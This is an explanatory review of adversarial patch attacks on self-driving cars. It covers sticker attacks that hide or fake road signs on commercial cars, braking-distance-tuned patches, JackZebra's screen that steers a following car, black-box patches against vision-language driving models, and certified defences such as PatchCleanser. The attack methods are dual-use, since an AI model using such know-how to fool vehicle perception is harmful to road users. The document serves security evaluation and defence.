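The two successful combinations worked on all three passes, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the published rate is based on video frames tested on research models, while Wang's team counted whole passes in real cars. Still, a carmaker that used the published rates as a forecast would have been badly wrong, and would have worried most about the attack with the highest published rate, which never worked.

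The two successful attacks hid the stop sign from the car that recognises both kinds of sign. Eykholt's stickers worked when the team had computed them on Faster R-CNN but not on YOLO v5, and the reverse was true of Zhao's. Nobody could have predicted these results from the papers.

The 6.67% is also a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker would not pick a pattern at random. Two of the six stop-sign patterns worked every time on the vulnerable car. Someone who rents the same car model can try patterns in private until one works, then use only that one. Morgulis and colleagues expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer to a commercial system, so they built a process for producing and evaluating many of them.

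With only three passes per combination, an attack that worked half the time would fail every pass in one case out of eight, so a zero for one combination does not rule out a serious weakness. The overall pattern is much better supported, because the 28 failed combinations add up to 84 passes without a success. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier tests on commercial cars, including Jia's, consisted of one attempt per attack. Their own tests took over two hours per car, and the light would have changed in a much longer session.

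The estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023 is too generous. It counts all sales by the five brands, including one that was not tested, and treats a single model as typical of its whole brand.

Maps cannot explain the failures, since no map would include temporary signs that researchers had put up on a roof. On a public road, a car's map might show a stop sign that its camera has missed. But Wang's team found no evidence in manuals or on official websites that the brands they tested combine the camera with other sources to recognise signs.

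### The 2017 dispute about distance

The patterns may have failed because they do not carry over to the models in these cars. They may also have worked for only part of the car's approach to the sign, a problem researchers were already arguing about in 2017.

In July of that year, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that changes in distance and angle make such attacks harmless to a moving car. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them. With one common attack method, 32% of the alterations stopped working at half a metre and 86% at 1.5 metres. They then drove a Lincoln with a camera on its windscreen towards larger prints. In the one clear error they describe, the detector labelled an altered sign as a sports ball for two frames and was right in all the others. They proposed that a car take a majority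 vote over recent frames, and thought adversarial examples might prove to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

The experiment was a weak test of what attackers can do. The detector found only 28% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so it was already close to its limits. The patterns were also computed for single pictures, without allowing for changes in viewpoint, a limitation that Athalye and colleagues overcame with their averaging method.

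By December, some of the sceptics had themselves built stop signs that fooled detectors. The signs in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) needed large, obvious changes, and they fooled detectors much more often from far away. Faster R-CNN detected one sign, placed in front of trees, in none of 17 distant frames, 4 of 14 at medium range and 8 of 11 close up. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) describes a similar result from the other side of the dispute. YOLO detected a stop sign with stickers only when the camera was close, which, according to the note, is probably too late to brake safely.

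By then, both sides had similar evidence that attacks tend to fail at close range. Whether this makes the attacks harmless depends on how a car responds to a late or brief detection, which no one had studied in commercial cars.

### What sign memory does to an attack

Wang and colleagues found that three of their four cars kept a sign in memory after it was removed, while the fourth, which recognised only stop signs, did not. With the car standing still, they put a sign in view for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. In every trial, the three cars behaved as if the sign were still there. A speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot, and a stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps an object for less than three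 seconds.

This design makes sense because a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards, and a truck may block the camera's view just before the car gets there. But it also means that a single detection anywhere on the approach can determine what the driver sees.

Suppose a car has *n* separate chances to detect a sign and store it, and an attack fools the car at each of them with probability *p*, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, so the probabilities multiply. An appearing attack fails only if it fails every time, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

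$$P_{\text{hiding}} = p^{\,n}, \qquad P_{\text{appearing}} = 1-(1-p)^{n}$$

With ten chances, the results are:

| Probability of fooling the car at each chance | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | Almost always (all but 1 in 10 billion) |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

A hiding attack that works on 90% of single frames fails on most approaches, while an appearing attack that works on 10% succeeds on most. The majority vote that Lu's team proposed would reverse this. If an attack had to succeed in at least six of its ten chances, the hiding attack would work on 99.8% of approaches and the appearing attack on about one in 7,000. A carmaker therefore has to choose between missing fewer real signs and displaying fewer false ones.

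The assumption of independence is weak because consecutive frames show almost the same picture, so an attack that works in one will usually work in the next. In the extreme case, where success at one chance guarantees success at all of them, both kinds of attack succeed with probability *p* however long the approach. Real approaches probably lie between this case and full independence. A hiding attack with *p* = 0.9 would then succeed between 35% and 90% of the time, and an appearing attack with *p* = 0.1 between 10% and 65%.

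The chance of success also changes with distance, which Wang and colleagues take into account in their own measures. In slightly different notation:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} f_i^{\,n/k}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-g_i)^{n/k}, \qquad n=\frac{d}{v\,t}$$

SysHA and SysAA estimate the system-level success of hiding and appearing attacks, respectively. The approach is divided into *k* equal stretches. In stretch *i*, the hiding attack works in a share *f*ᵢ of the frames and the appearing attack in a share *g*ᵢ. The system normally first detects the sign at distance *d*, the car travels at speed *v*, and the shortest detection that the car will store lasts for time *t*. So *n* is the number of such detections that fit into the approach. If an attack's success rate is the same in every stretch, the measures reduce to the simple formulas above. Both measures still multiply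 across stretches as if the stretches were independent.

The team did not know *t* exactly. One second, the shortest time they tried, was always enough, so they averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. They then measured the three hiding attacks outdoors against the research models that the original papers had targeted. Eykholt's stickers hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but their estimated system-level success was only 6.6%, mainly because they worked in 10% of frames between five and ten metres from the sign. Jia's attack worked in 47.5% of frames and had an estimated system-level success of 5.2%. For Zhao's attack, the figures were 87.1% and 45.1%. Against six other research models, the three attacks worked in an average of 39.1% of frames, and their average system-level success was 12.6%.

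That last figure is close to the 6.67% in real cars, and Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed. But memory can only be part of the explanation, because none of the six stop-sign patterns fooled the one car without it, and the car that two patterns did fool has it. Those two patterns must have worked almost continuously for more than 20 seconds, three times in a row. The simplest explanation for most of the other failures is that the patterns did not transfer to the cars' models, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

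The low speed probably made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a road. If a car first detects a sign at 30 metres and needs one second to store it, it has about 13 chances to store it at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. For an attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance, the formula gives an overall success rate of 24% at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. Motion blur might reduce the difference, but a carmaker should still not take a failed attack in a car park as proof of safety at road speed.

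The estimates may also understate the danger for stop signs, for the reason the 2017 note raised. The measure counts a hiding attack as a failure if the sign appears on the car's display at any time before the car passes it. Eykholt's stickers worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres and in 65.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. A car at 30 mph that first detects the sign at 15 metres will reach it in 1.1 seconds, less than half the reaction time that the dirty-road researchers allowed a driver. A driver who relied on the display would run the stop sign, even though the measure would count the attack as a failure.

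McAfee's tape attack was different because the camera still detected the sign but misread it. The result of such an attack depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If it does, the attacker needs to fool the camera just before the car passes a speed limit sign; otherwise, the first reading counts. Wang's team left this question for later work, but a manufacturer can check its own software.

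### Fake signs on two cars

If this account of memory is right, an appearing attack does not have to be sophisticated. Zhao and colleagues had put a small pattern for short range inside a larger one for long range. When Wang and colleagues added this design to an appearing attack, the share of frames in which the attack worked rose from under 70% to over 80%, but its estimated system-level success rose only from 98.2% to 100%. Wang and colleagues did not try appearing attacks on the four cars.

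A later study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested an attack called DiffSign on cars. DiffSign uses an image generator that turns written descriptions into pictures. The researchers describe a real sign but replace the part people rely on to recognise it, for example putting a ghost where the word "STOP" would be. They then adjust the generator's inputs until the object detector YOLO v5 detects the sign, while a second model checks that the picture still fits the altered description. The result looks like street art or an advertisement. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained the real sign, compared with 90% for a picture of a genuine sign.

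The team tested two cars from leading brands, again unnamed, on a sunny afternoon. They used posters meant to be read as a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign, placed straight ahead or to one side. They drove past ten times in each scenario, moving the car away after each run to clear its memory so that one success couldn't carry over into the next. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs.

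This result differs from the earlier failures in the direction the formulas predict. Wang and colleagues tried to hide real signs, while Ma and colleagues tried to make false ones appear, which should be much easier in a car with memory.

These results do not confirm the memory model, however, because DiffSign is also much stronger than Zhao's appearing attack on individual frames. Its speed limit poster fooled YOLO v5 in more than 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. In simulated scenes, its stop-sign version had an average success rate of 82.7% across eight detectors, compared with 17.0% for Zhao's attack. A pattern that effective would work on most cars with or without memory. A better test would show both kinds of car a weak appearing pattern, one that works in perhaps 10% or 20% of frames. Neither paper reports such a test. The two papers also share two authors, so they are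 not independent evidence.

Ma and colleagues' false stop sign worked in only 47.8% of frames at night, but they say that the car's memory of detected signs would raise this to 100% at system level. The claim is plausible, since with five independent chances at that rate, the sign would work at least once 96% of the time. However, they did not test it on a real car, as all their runs with real cars were in daylight.

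It is also unclear why DiffSign transfers so well, as the team acknowledge. The posters may keep enough of a real sign's outline and colours that many detectors would accept them. In simulation, the speed limit attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time when the researchers left the detector out of the calculation, so including it clearly matters for research models. They report no such control for the cars. An ordinary round poster with a red border might have fooled the cars too, which would be a more basic problem for the manufacturers than adversarial patches.

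On real cars, both teams recorded only what the display showed. In simulation, Ma's team also found that a false DiffSign stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway is a nuisance if the car only displays it, but it could cause a rear-end collision if the cruise control adopts it.

### What a carmaker learns from a published attack

Researchers still mostly report results on research models, so a carmaker can learn very little about its own cars from a published success rate. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes patches along the edge of a sign that succeed up to 90% of the time against research classifiers. A manufacturer cannot conclude from that figure that its cars are in danger, or from the 28 failures on the car park roof that they are safe.

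The carmaker does learn that a certain kind of pattern is worth trying, and roughly how to make it. It can then find out much more than an outside team could, because it can see which frames the camera misread, look up how long a detection must last before the car stores it, drive at full speed on a closed track, and, if it has access to the weights, compute patterns directly on its own model. Wang's team got a useful answer from borrowed and rented cars without any of these advantages.

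Companies could test a few strong attacks of each kind and repeat the tests when the software changes. This would address the main objection to testing, which is that researchers publish far more attacks than any company could test. The tests should cover both hiding and appearing attacks, since a design that resists one may be more vulnerable to the other.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raises a different objection, that the pattern itself hardly matters because anyone who wants to hide a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs on them. Designers of self-driving cars therefore have to make sure the car stays safe when it misses a sign or detects a false one, whatever the cause. This is right, and it suggests that a carmaker should first test what its car does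 after such an error. If the car handles it safely, a new sticker pattern is not urgent. But the carmaker still needs to know how often its camera makes these errors and whether someone can cause them at will, because a precaution that is adequate for a rare accident may not be enough if every passing car gets the same sign wrong.

Wang and colleagues told all four companies about their results, so the maker of the vulnerable car knows that two sets of stickers hid a stop sign from it on every pass. They do not report whether that company changed anything. They also do not identify which of the five listed models is affected, so owners of those models depend on the manufacturer to fix the weakness or warn them.

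## Patches tested against complete driving systems

The car park tests recorded which signs a car displayed, but not how a self-driving car would act after missing one. Tracking software may retain a sign that the camera has stopped detecting, the sign may be on a map, and lidar or radar may detect an obstacle that the camera has missed. Mobileye argued that autonomous cars would have backups of this kind.

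Researchers have tested the argument mostly in simulators. It holds for some attacks on some systems, and the outcome can depend on a single rule or on how hard the car brakes.

### How rarely researchers tested the whole system

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers published between 2017 and 2021 on the security of AI in self-driving cars. Forty-eight presented new attacks. More than 86% of the work targeted perception, and none of it examined the software that predicts other road users' movements or plans the car's path.

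The survey describes two gaps between a laboratory result and a crash. An attacker first has to turn a change in pixels into something physical, such as a sticker. The model's error then has to change what the car does, which may not happen if the missed object is still far away or if the tracker fills in the missing detections. Shen and colleagues considered it especially serious that whole systems were generally not tested, because researchers might keep improving attacks and defences that make no difference to a car. When they tried stop-sign attacks in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the results for the detector and for the whole system often contradicted each other. Several of the researchers worked for Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, so at least one deployer has known about the problem since 2022.

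Some new papers still test patches only on the object detector. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed a patch on two detectors and tested it on a third, SSD. SSD's average precision, a standard accuracy score, was 32% with the patch and 57% with a plain grey one, so the attack did transfer. The team also put patches on trucks in a driving simulator, but they only fed the images to a detector, so the paper doesn't show whether a car would have hit the truck.

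### Hiding a stop sign at the wrong distance

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the same stop-sign attacks succeeded against the detector alone and against the complete driving system. The team printed full-size altered signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. For each stretch of road, they calculated how often a detector missed the sign. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign at the measured rates. The rest of the car's software was a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system and the speed control from openpilot.

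The team tested five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The attacks' success rate against the detectors alone was as high as 71.2%, but none made the car run the stop sign. The tracker always registered the sign before the car reached the last point where it could brake in time, which at 30 mph was about 15 metres from the stop line. Under one attack, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, far too often for the tracker to drop it.

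The 71.2% figure overstates the contrast. It is the average miss rate over nine stretches of road, five of which lay beyond 20 metres, where YOLO v2 could not detect even an unaltered sign. The same calculation gives a miss rate of 66.4% for the unaltered sign, so the stickers added less than five percentage points and left very little for the rest of the car to correct.

The result also depended on the brakes. A car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* needs this distance to stop:

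$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 35 mph (15.6 metres per second), a car needs about 20 metres to stop when braking hard at 6 metres per second squared, and about 36 metres when braking more gently at 3.4. Another attack made YOLO v5 miss the sign in 96.1% of frames between 30 and 35 metres, but in only 11.8% between 20 and 25 metres, where a car that brakes hard can still stop in time. The attack never caused a violation with hard braking, but with gentle braking the car ran the sign in 20% of runs using Apollo's tracker settings and 50% using those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. Some of these failures may not be due to the attack, since YOLO v5 detected an unaltered sign in only about half of frames at 30 to 35 metres. Either way, a company that softened the braking for comfort could lose its safety margin without changing the vision model.

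The random deletions may have made the tracker look better than it is. With Apollo's settings, the tracker drops an object after six missed frames in a row. If a detector misses half of all frames independently, the chance that it misses any given six in a row is 1 in 64. Real misses tend to cluster, which makes runs of six more common.

### Redesigning the attack around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then changed the attacks to suit the car. Earlier attackers had trained their patterns equally on all apparent sizes of the sign. But a sign's apparent size *s* is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at constant speed spends most of the approach seeing a small sign. The number of frames at each size falls with the square of the size, and the team trained the pattern in those proportions:

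$$p(s_i) = \frac{1/s_i^2}{\sum_k 1/s_k^2}$$

They also limited training to distances between the furthest point at which the detector normally finds the sign and the last point at which the car can still brake for it. Detecting the sign any later would not prevent a violation.

With both changes, the violation rate rose from zero to an average of about 70%. The car ran the stop sign in every trial with YOLO v2 at 25 mph, YOLO v3 at 30 mph and YOLO v5 at 35 mph. It did so in only 10% of trials with YOLO v5 at 25 mph, when it could stop in a shorter distance. The team counted only speeds at which the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign.

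The team also attacked pedestrian detection, using an existing T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors. They did not redesign the pattern, but added it digitally to real video. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds, and in 82% after the same two changes. The tracker that had defeated every published stop-sign attack in the main test therefore protected pedestrians much less. A carmaker that cited the stop-sign result as proof that tracking solves the problem would be ignoring the pedestrian results in the same paper.

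### Three complete driving agents

In the 2023 test, the researchers assembled the car's software themselves. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked complete driving agents that other teams had built. The agents came from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in which they steer a car through the CARLA simulator. An agent includes everything between the sensors and the steering, throttle and brake.

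The team chose the agents Rails, NEAT and TCP and left their code unchanged. All three use a camera and no lidar. Rails turns images directly into driving commands. NEAT predicts waypoints, which are positions the car should pass through next, and TCP predicts both waypoints and commands. A PID controller turns waypoints into steering by responding to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. If the path predicted by NEAT or TCP points too far away from the next GPS point on the route, the agent ignores the path and steers towards the GPS point.

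The attacker in this study knows all the weights of the vision model but nothing about the controllers or rules. The researchers drove each agent through the chosen place several times and recorded what its camera saw. They then computed stopping patches, meant to produce maximum braking or pull the waypoints back towards the car, and steering patches, meant to turn the predicted path towards a chosen angle. They tested the steering patches on a straight road, where the aim was to make the car swing left into the opposing lane, and at a right turn, where the aim was to make it go straight on.

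The stopping patches made the car halt and fail to finish its route with all three agents. With TCP, the result was the same in all three repetitions, and a patch of random noise had no effect.

The steering patches fooled the models without moving the cars off course. The researchers then switched off the GPS rule, and separately fed a false steering angle into the software, to find out what had blocked the attack:

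| Test | TCP | NEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Steering patch, agent unchanged | Car stays on course | Car stays on course |
| Steering patch, GPS rule off | Car leaves its lane | Car stays on course |
| Constant false angle, agent unchanged | Car stays on course | Car stays on course |
| Constant false angle, GPS rule off | Car leaves its lane | Car leaves its lane |

The GPS rule clearly made the difference for TCP, but the explanation for NEAT is less clear. Wong and colleagues think NEAT's PID controller probably stopped the patch once the rule was off. But the same controller passed on a constant false angle, so it does not block steering just because it is wrong. The patch had only weakened NEAT's right turn, and a controller that smooths its input might absorb a weak or unsteady change in steering but let the effect of a stronger patch through.

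The GPS rule is a better safeguard because it uses information that a printed pattern cannot change. The researchers calculated that it makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town, but an attack might still work in up to 70%. An attacker who knew the rule could choose one of those locations, or aim for a deviation too small to trigger it. Earlier research had also found that such rules can cause mistakes in ordinary driving.

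None of the agents had a similar safeguard against a false stop. Such a safeguard would be hard to design, because software that overrides a decision to brake may override a correct one. Stopping is usually the safe response to uncertainty, and an attacker can exploit that. A robotaxi that stops in a fast lane for no reason endangers the people behind it, and one that stays stopped can block a street.

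The attacks were simulated and targeted research agents published in 2021 and 2022. The team knew of no deployed vehicle that used those agents. The result also depended on lighting. A stopping patch failed against TCP when the team computed it without correcting for how the simulator renders colours. For the successful patches, the team switched off lighting effects on the patch surface, which is impossible with a printed patch in sunlight.

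### Planners that check their own work

The GPS rule sat outside the neural network. Many newer systems are end-to-end, meaning that one trained network turns camera images into a planned path, and some have no separate check on that path. *Off the Rails* tested four planners of this kind. Each has a fixed list of up to 16,384 possible paths, and a part of the network called the scoring head scores each path. The planner outputs the path with the highest score, and no later step checks whether that path runs into something.

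Two of the four, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, do score each path for collision risk. But they calculate the risk from the same image features as everything else, so a patch that corrupts those features can corrupt the safety score too. The attack, named DERAIL, looks for a pattern that favours driving fast towards the vehicle ahead, drifting sideways or braking suddenly. The collision rates with a printed-style patch were:

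| Planner | No patch | Random pattern | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The random patterns had little effect, so the increases in collisions come from the patch's computed pattern and not from covering part of the picture. The collision rate rose tenfold for DiffusionDrive but barely changed for GTRS-DP, which crashed far too often to be used in a product even without the patch. GTRS-Dense had the lowest collision rate with the patch, but GTRS-Aug did much worse, although both use collision scores. Learned safety scores may help, but a company could not rely on them without testing.

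The test was fairly easy for the attacker. The researchers knew each planner's weights, computed one patch for each recorded drive and evaluated it on the same scenes, pasting it digitally onto the nearest vehicle, 5 to 10 metres ahead. The test was also not closed-loop, because the planner chose a path from recorded pictures and a simulator scored that path, but the pictures were never updated to show what the car would have seen after its first wrong move. A real car replans many times a second and might recover.

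The researchers tested whether the attack transfers between planners by altering camera pixels instead of using patches. Changes computed for one planner had almost no effect on planners of a different family, though they had some effect within the GTRS family. An attacker without the company's model, or something close to it, would therefore probably fail with this method.

### Steering a car from the vehicle in front

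Constant replanning protects a car only if the attacker cannot respond to it. The dirty-road researchers had calculated the car's reactions in advance. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called JackZebra, in which the attacker watches the victim and changes the pattern during the drive. A car with a screen on its back drives about 12 metres ahead of a self-driving car and leads it to a destination the attacker has chosen.

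The attackers first compute five patches, for steering 18 or 6 degrees left, straight on, and 6 or 18 degrees right. During the drive, a rear camera estimates where the victim is, and a simple formula gives the correction needed:

$$\Delta\phi = -k_l\, l_v - k_\theta\, \Delta\theta$$

Here *l*ᵥ is the victim's sideways distance from the attacker's route and Δ*θ* is the angle between its heading and that route. The constants *k* set how strongly the attack responds to each. The screen then shows the patch whose effect on steering is closest to the desired change Δ*φ*. If the victim begins to turn back towards its own route, the next patch steers it back towards the attacker's.

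The team tested 39 routes in CARLA, each with one to three intersections where the attacker's route differed from the victim's. They attacked two driving models and knew the weights of both. One was a version of TCP, and the other was SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, which combines an image network with a language model and outputs a path. With each model, the attack brought the victim within six metres of the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of the 39 routes. On routes with three such intersections, it succeeded on 10 of 13 with each model.

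TCP had resisted the steering patches of Wong and colleagues but usually followed JackZebra's. This may be because JackZebra used a moving, changeable screen, or because the teams used different versions of TCP. Sun and colleagues do not mention the GPS rule that had protected TCP in the earlier study. Its absence would readily explain the different results, but if the rule was active, JackZebra overcame the best safeguard in that study. Testing the attack with the rule on and then off would show whether the rule accounts for the difference.

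Driving models learn to follow traffic, so some of the victim models might have followed the car in front even without a patch. The study describes no simulated run with the same lead car and a blank screen, which would have tested this. But following the car would not explain why the models' steering changed in the intended direction after about three quarters of the patch changes.

There is much less evidence from outside white-box simulation. The team tested whether patches transferred between versions of TCP that share the same type of image network, on four routes. One target version followed the attacker's whole route every time, and another covered between 79% and 100% of it. This might resemble a car that has had a software update since the attacker obtained its model, but not a car from another company. The physical test used a small hobby car indoors, programmed to drive straight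 behind a second one with a phone on its back. The left patch turned the steering 20.5 degrees left on average and the right patch up to 13.1 degrees right, compared with about one degree without a patch. This shows that the patches can steer a physical camera-driven car, but the team did not lead it to a false destination.

A robotaxi operator should easily notice even a successful attack of this kind. The operator knows the route and can compare it with the car's position, so a missed turn should raise an alarm within seconds. The outcome then depends on whether the alarm makes the car stop somewhere safe or merely plan a new route and continue behind the attacker.

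### Models that explain what they see

Vision-language models describe a road scene in words and recommend an action. Such a model might recognize that a strange poster on a bus shelter has no bearing on whether a pedestrian is crossing, but it might also obey words on a sign, which an attacker could write without computing a patch. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three of these models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in CARLA. BMW partly funded the work.

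In one scene, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and a one-square-metre patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the models recommend accelerating. In the other, the car drove past a billboard on a motorway at 85 km/h, and the patch was meant to make the models recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier.

The attackers did not know the models' weights. They made small random changes to a patch, checked how the model's answer changed, and adjusted the patch to bring the answer closer to the one they wanted. This took about 6,000 queries per patch. An attacker cannot easily send that many queries to the software in a robotaxi, although the paper calls the method realistic. Its description of the process names only Dolphins as the model queried, so it is unclear whether the patches for the other two models were computed on those models or transferred from Dolphins.

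With the patch, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without it. The longest run of consecutive wrong answers averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, which is more than three seconds at one frame every half second. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that requiring agreement across three to five frames would not help.

The models' explanations were not a reliable safeguard either. Dolphins' explanations mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3% of frames without the patch and 21.2% with it, and fluently described a clear road. LeapVAD's explanations still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames, but its output recommended accelerating in 68.4%, so at least one frame in six had both a mention of the pedestrian and a recommendation to accelerate. The measurement may have inflated this overlap, because it searched the text for words such as "pedestrian"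 and would also count a sentence saying that no pedestrian was there.

All of these figures measure model-level success. The study reports what the models recommended, not whether a car hit the pedestrian or the barrier. An emergency braking system with its own radar could ignore a recommendation to accelerate, so the results show a weakness in the models but not how much damage it would cause in a car.

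### Safety evidence after a change of architecture

In 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that industry mostly used modular systems, with separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, partly because engineers could build fixed safety rules into them. In 2026, Sun and colleagues wrote that learned models that turn camera images into driving decisions were central to many modern self-driving systems. A deployer that switches from a modular system to one built around such a model may remove safeguards that its earlier safety evidence relied on.

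Suppose a company argues in its safety case (a documented argument that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use) that a patch might mislead the vision model but the route check would override false steering. This was true for TCP in the tested locations, but with the route check off, the same patch and model sent the car out of its lane. If the company replaces the check with a learned planner, it no longer has evidence for its claim, even if the new planner drives better in every ordinary test.

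End-to-end systems are not necessarily easier to attack. GTRS-Dense had a lower collision rate with a patch than GTRS-DP had without one. A network trained on the whole scene may also detect an intersection when it misses the stop sign. A change of architecture could make a system safer or more vulnerable, so the company has to repeat the test after making one.

None of these experiments tested a robotaxi company's current software or an end-to-end system on sale. A robotaxi with lidar, radar and a detailed map has safeguards that the three CARLA agents lacked, so the agents' failure rates do not apply to it. Extra sensors help most when one object cannot fool them all. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which physical attacks caused matching errors in camera and lidar, so having several sensors does not by itself show that a vehicle can resist a physical attack.

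The company knows which safeguards its vehicles have and can switch them off one at a time in a simulator, as Wong and colleagues did from outside with public code. A change to the planner, the tracker or the braking is as good a reason to repeat the tests as a new vision model. Because a difference in simulated lighting made a working patch fail, the company would still need to confirm a pass in the simulator with printed patches on a closed track.

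## Patch defences and how their robustness is measured

A company whose vehicle fails one of these tests can choose from many published defences. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, reviews 237 papers on attacks of all kinds, including patches. It classes 115 as defence papers and 68 as attack papers, but only 33 of the defence papers deal specifically with autonomous systems such as cars and robots.

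A few defences have certified robustness, which is a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the output on a given image. Most have only experimental results, which cover only the attacks that researchers tried.

### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser is the standard example of a certified defence. It works with any image classifier, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends it to pictures with several labels, still treats it as the state of the art for pictures with one. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, started from the observation that a classifier usually works again once something covers the patch. Nobody knows in advance where the patch is, so the software tries a whole set of masks, which are blank squares placed over the picture. Any patch of the assumed size must fit completely under at least one of them. The software then works as follows:

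1. It puts each mask on the picture in turn and classifies every masked copy. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each copy with a minority label and adds every mask in the set as a second mask. If the label stays the same with every second mask, it outputs that label.
3. If no minority label passes this check, it outputs the majority label.

A minority label can win because most masks miss the patch, so the attacker may control most of the first-round labels.

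Suppose the picture is a strip of six pixels showing a stop sign, and a patch can be up to two pixels wide. Three masks are enough: A covers pixels 1 to 3, B covers 3 to 5, and C covers 4 to 6. Suppose also that the classifier labels the clean strip "stop" under every single mask and every pair of masks. An attacker now puts a patch on pixels 5 and 6 to get the label "45 mph":

| Masks on the strip | Patch pixels still visible | Label |
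|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 6 | 45 mph |
| B | 6 | 45 mph |
| C | None | Stop |
| C and A | None | Stop |
| C and B | None | Stop |

In the first round, two masked copies are labelled "45 mph" and one, C, is labelled "stop". The software then adds second masks to C. Because C's first mask covers the patch, C always matches the clean strip under the same masks. The label is therefore always "stop", and the software outputs it.

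No other pattern on those two pixels would do better. The first-round masks can never all produce the same wrong label, because mask C always produces "stop". If the attacker makes mask A produce a different minority label, such as "yield", the software adds C as a second mask, the label changes to "stop", and "yield" fails the check. The software outputs a majority label only when no minority label passes, and "stop" always passes when it is in the minority. The same argument applies wherever the patch is, since some mask always covers it. To certify a picture, a tester therefore only has to confirm that the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks, without running any attack.

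### What the certificate covers and costs

Xiang and colleagues' main test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each picture was 224 pixels square, and the assumed patch was a square about 32 pixels wide, covering 2% of the picture. They used 36 masks. For at least one mask to cover the whole patch wherever it sits, each mask has to be as wide as the patch plus the step between masks, minus one pixel, or 64 pixels here. Two such masks can cover 16% of the picture.

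| Classifier | Accuracy without a patch | Certified accuracy | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.8% | None | Not reported |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |
| PatchCleanser, set up for speed | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |
| Best earlier certified defence | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |

Certified accuracy, here 62.1%, is the share of test pictures for which the proof works. The other 37.9% consists of 16.1% that the defended classifier gets wrong even without a patch and 21.8% that it gets right but for which the proof fails. An attack on these 21.8% may or may not exist.

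A car at 30 mph travels nine metres in 672 milliseconds and about one metre in 79. Xiang and colleagues suggest using several processors or defending only some video frames. An attacker can also slow the software down, because a picture that causes many disagreements in the first round may need up to 1,296 classifications instead of 36.

The assumed patch size matters even more. Certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and to 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the picture. If the real patch is larger than the company assumed, the proof does not apply. Splitting the patch also helps the attacker. In a test on 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the picture but 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. The stickers in one of the tests described earlier covered about 19% of the sign, in several pieces, far outside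 the conditions of the 62.1% result.

Masking may also work less well on road signs than on photographs of dogs. A classifier can still recognise a dog when its tail is covered, but it cannot tell a 35 mph sign from an 85 mph sign when the first digit is covered. A company would have to measure certified accuracy on its own signs, because the ImageNet figure could be much too high or too low for those signs.

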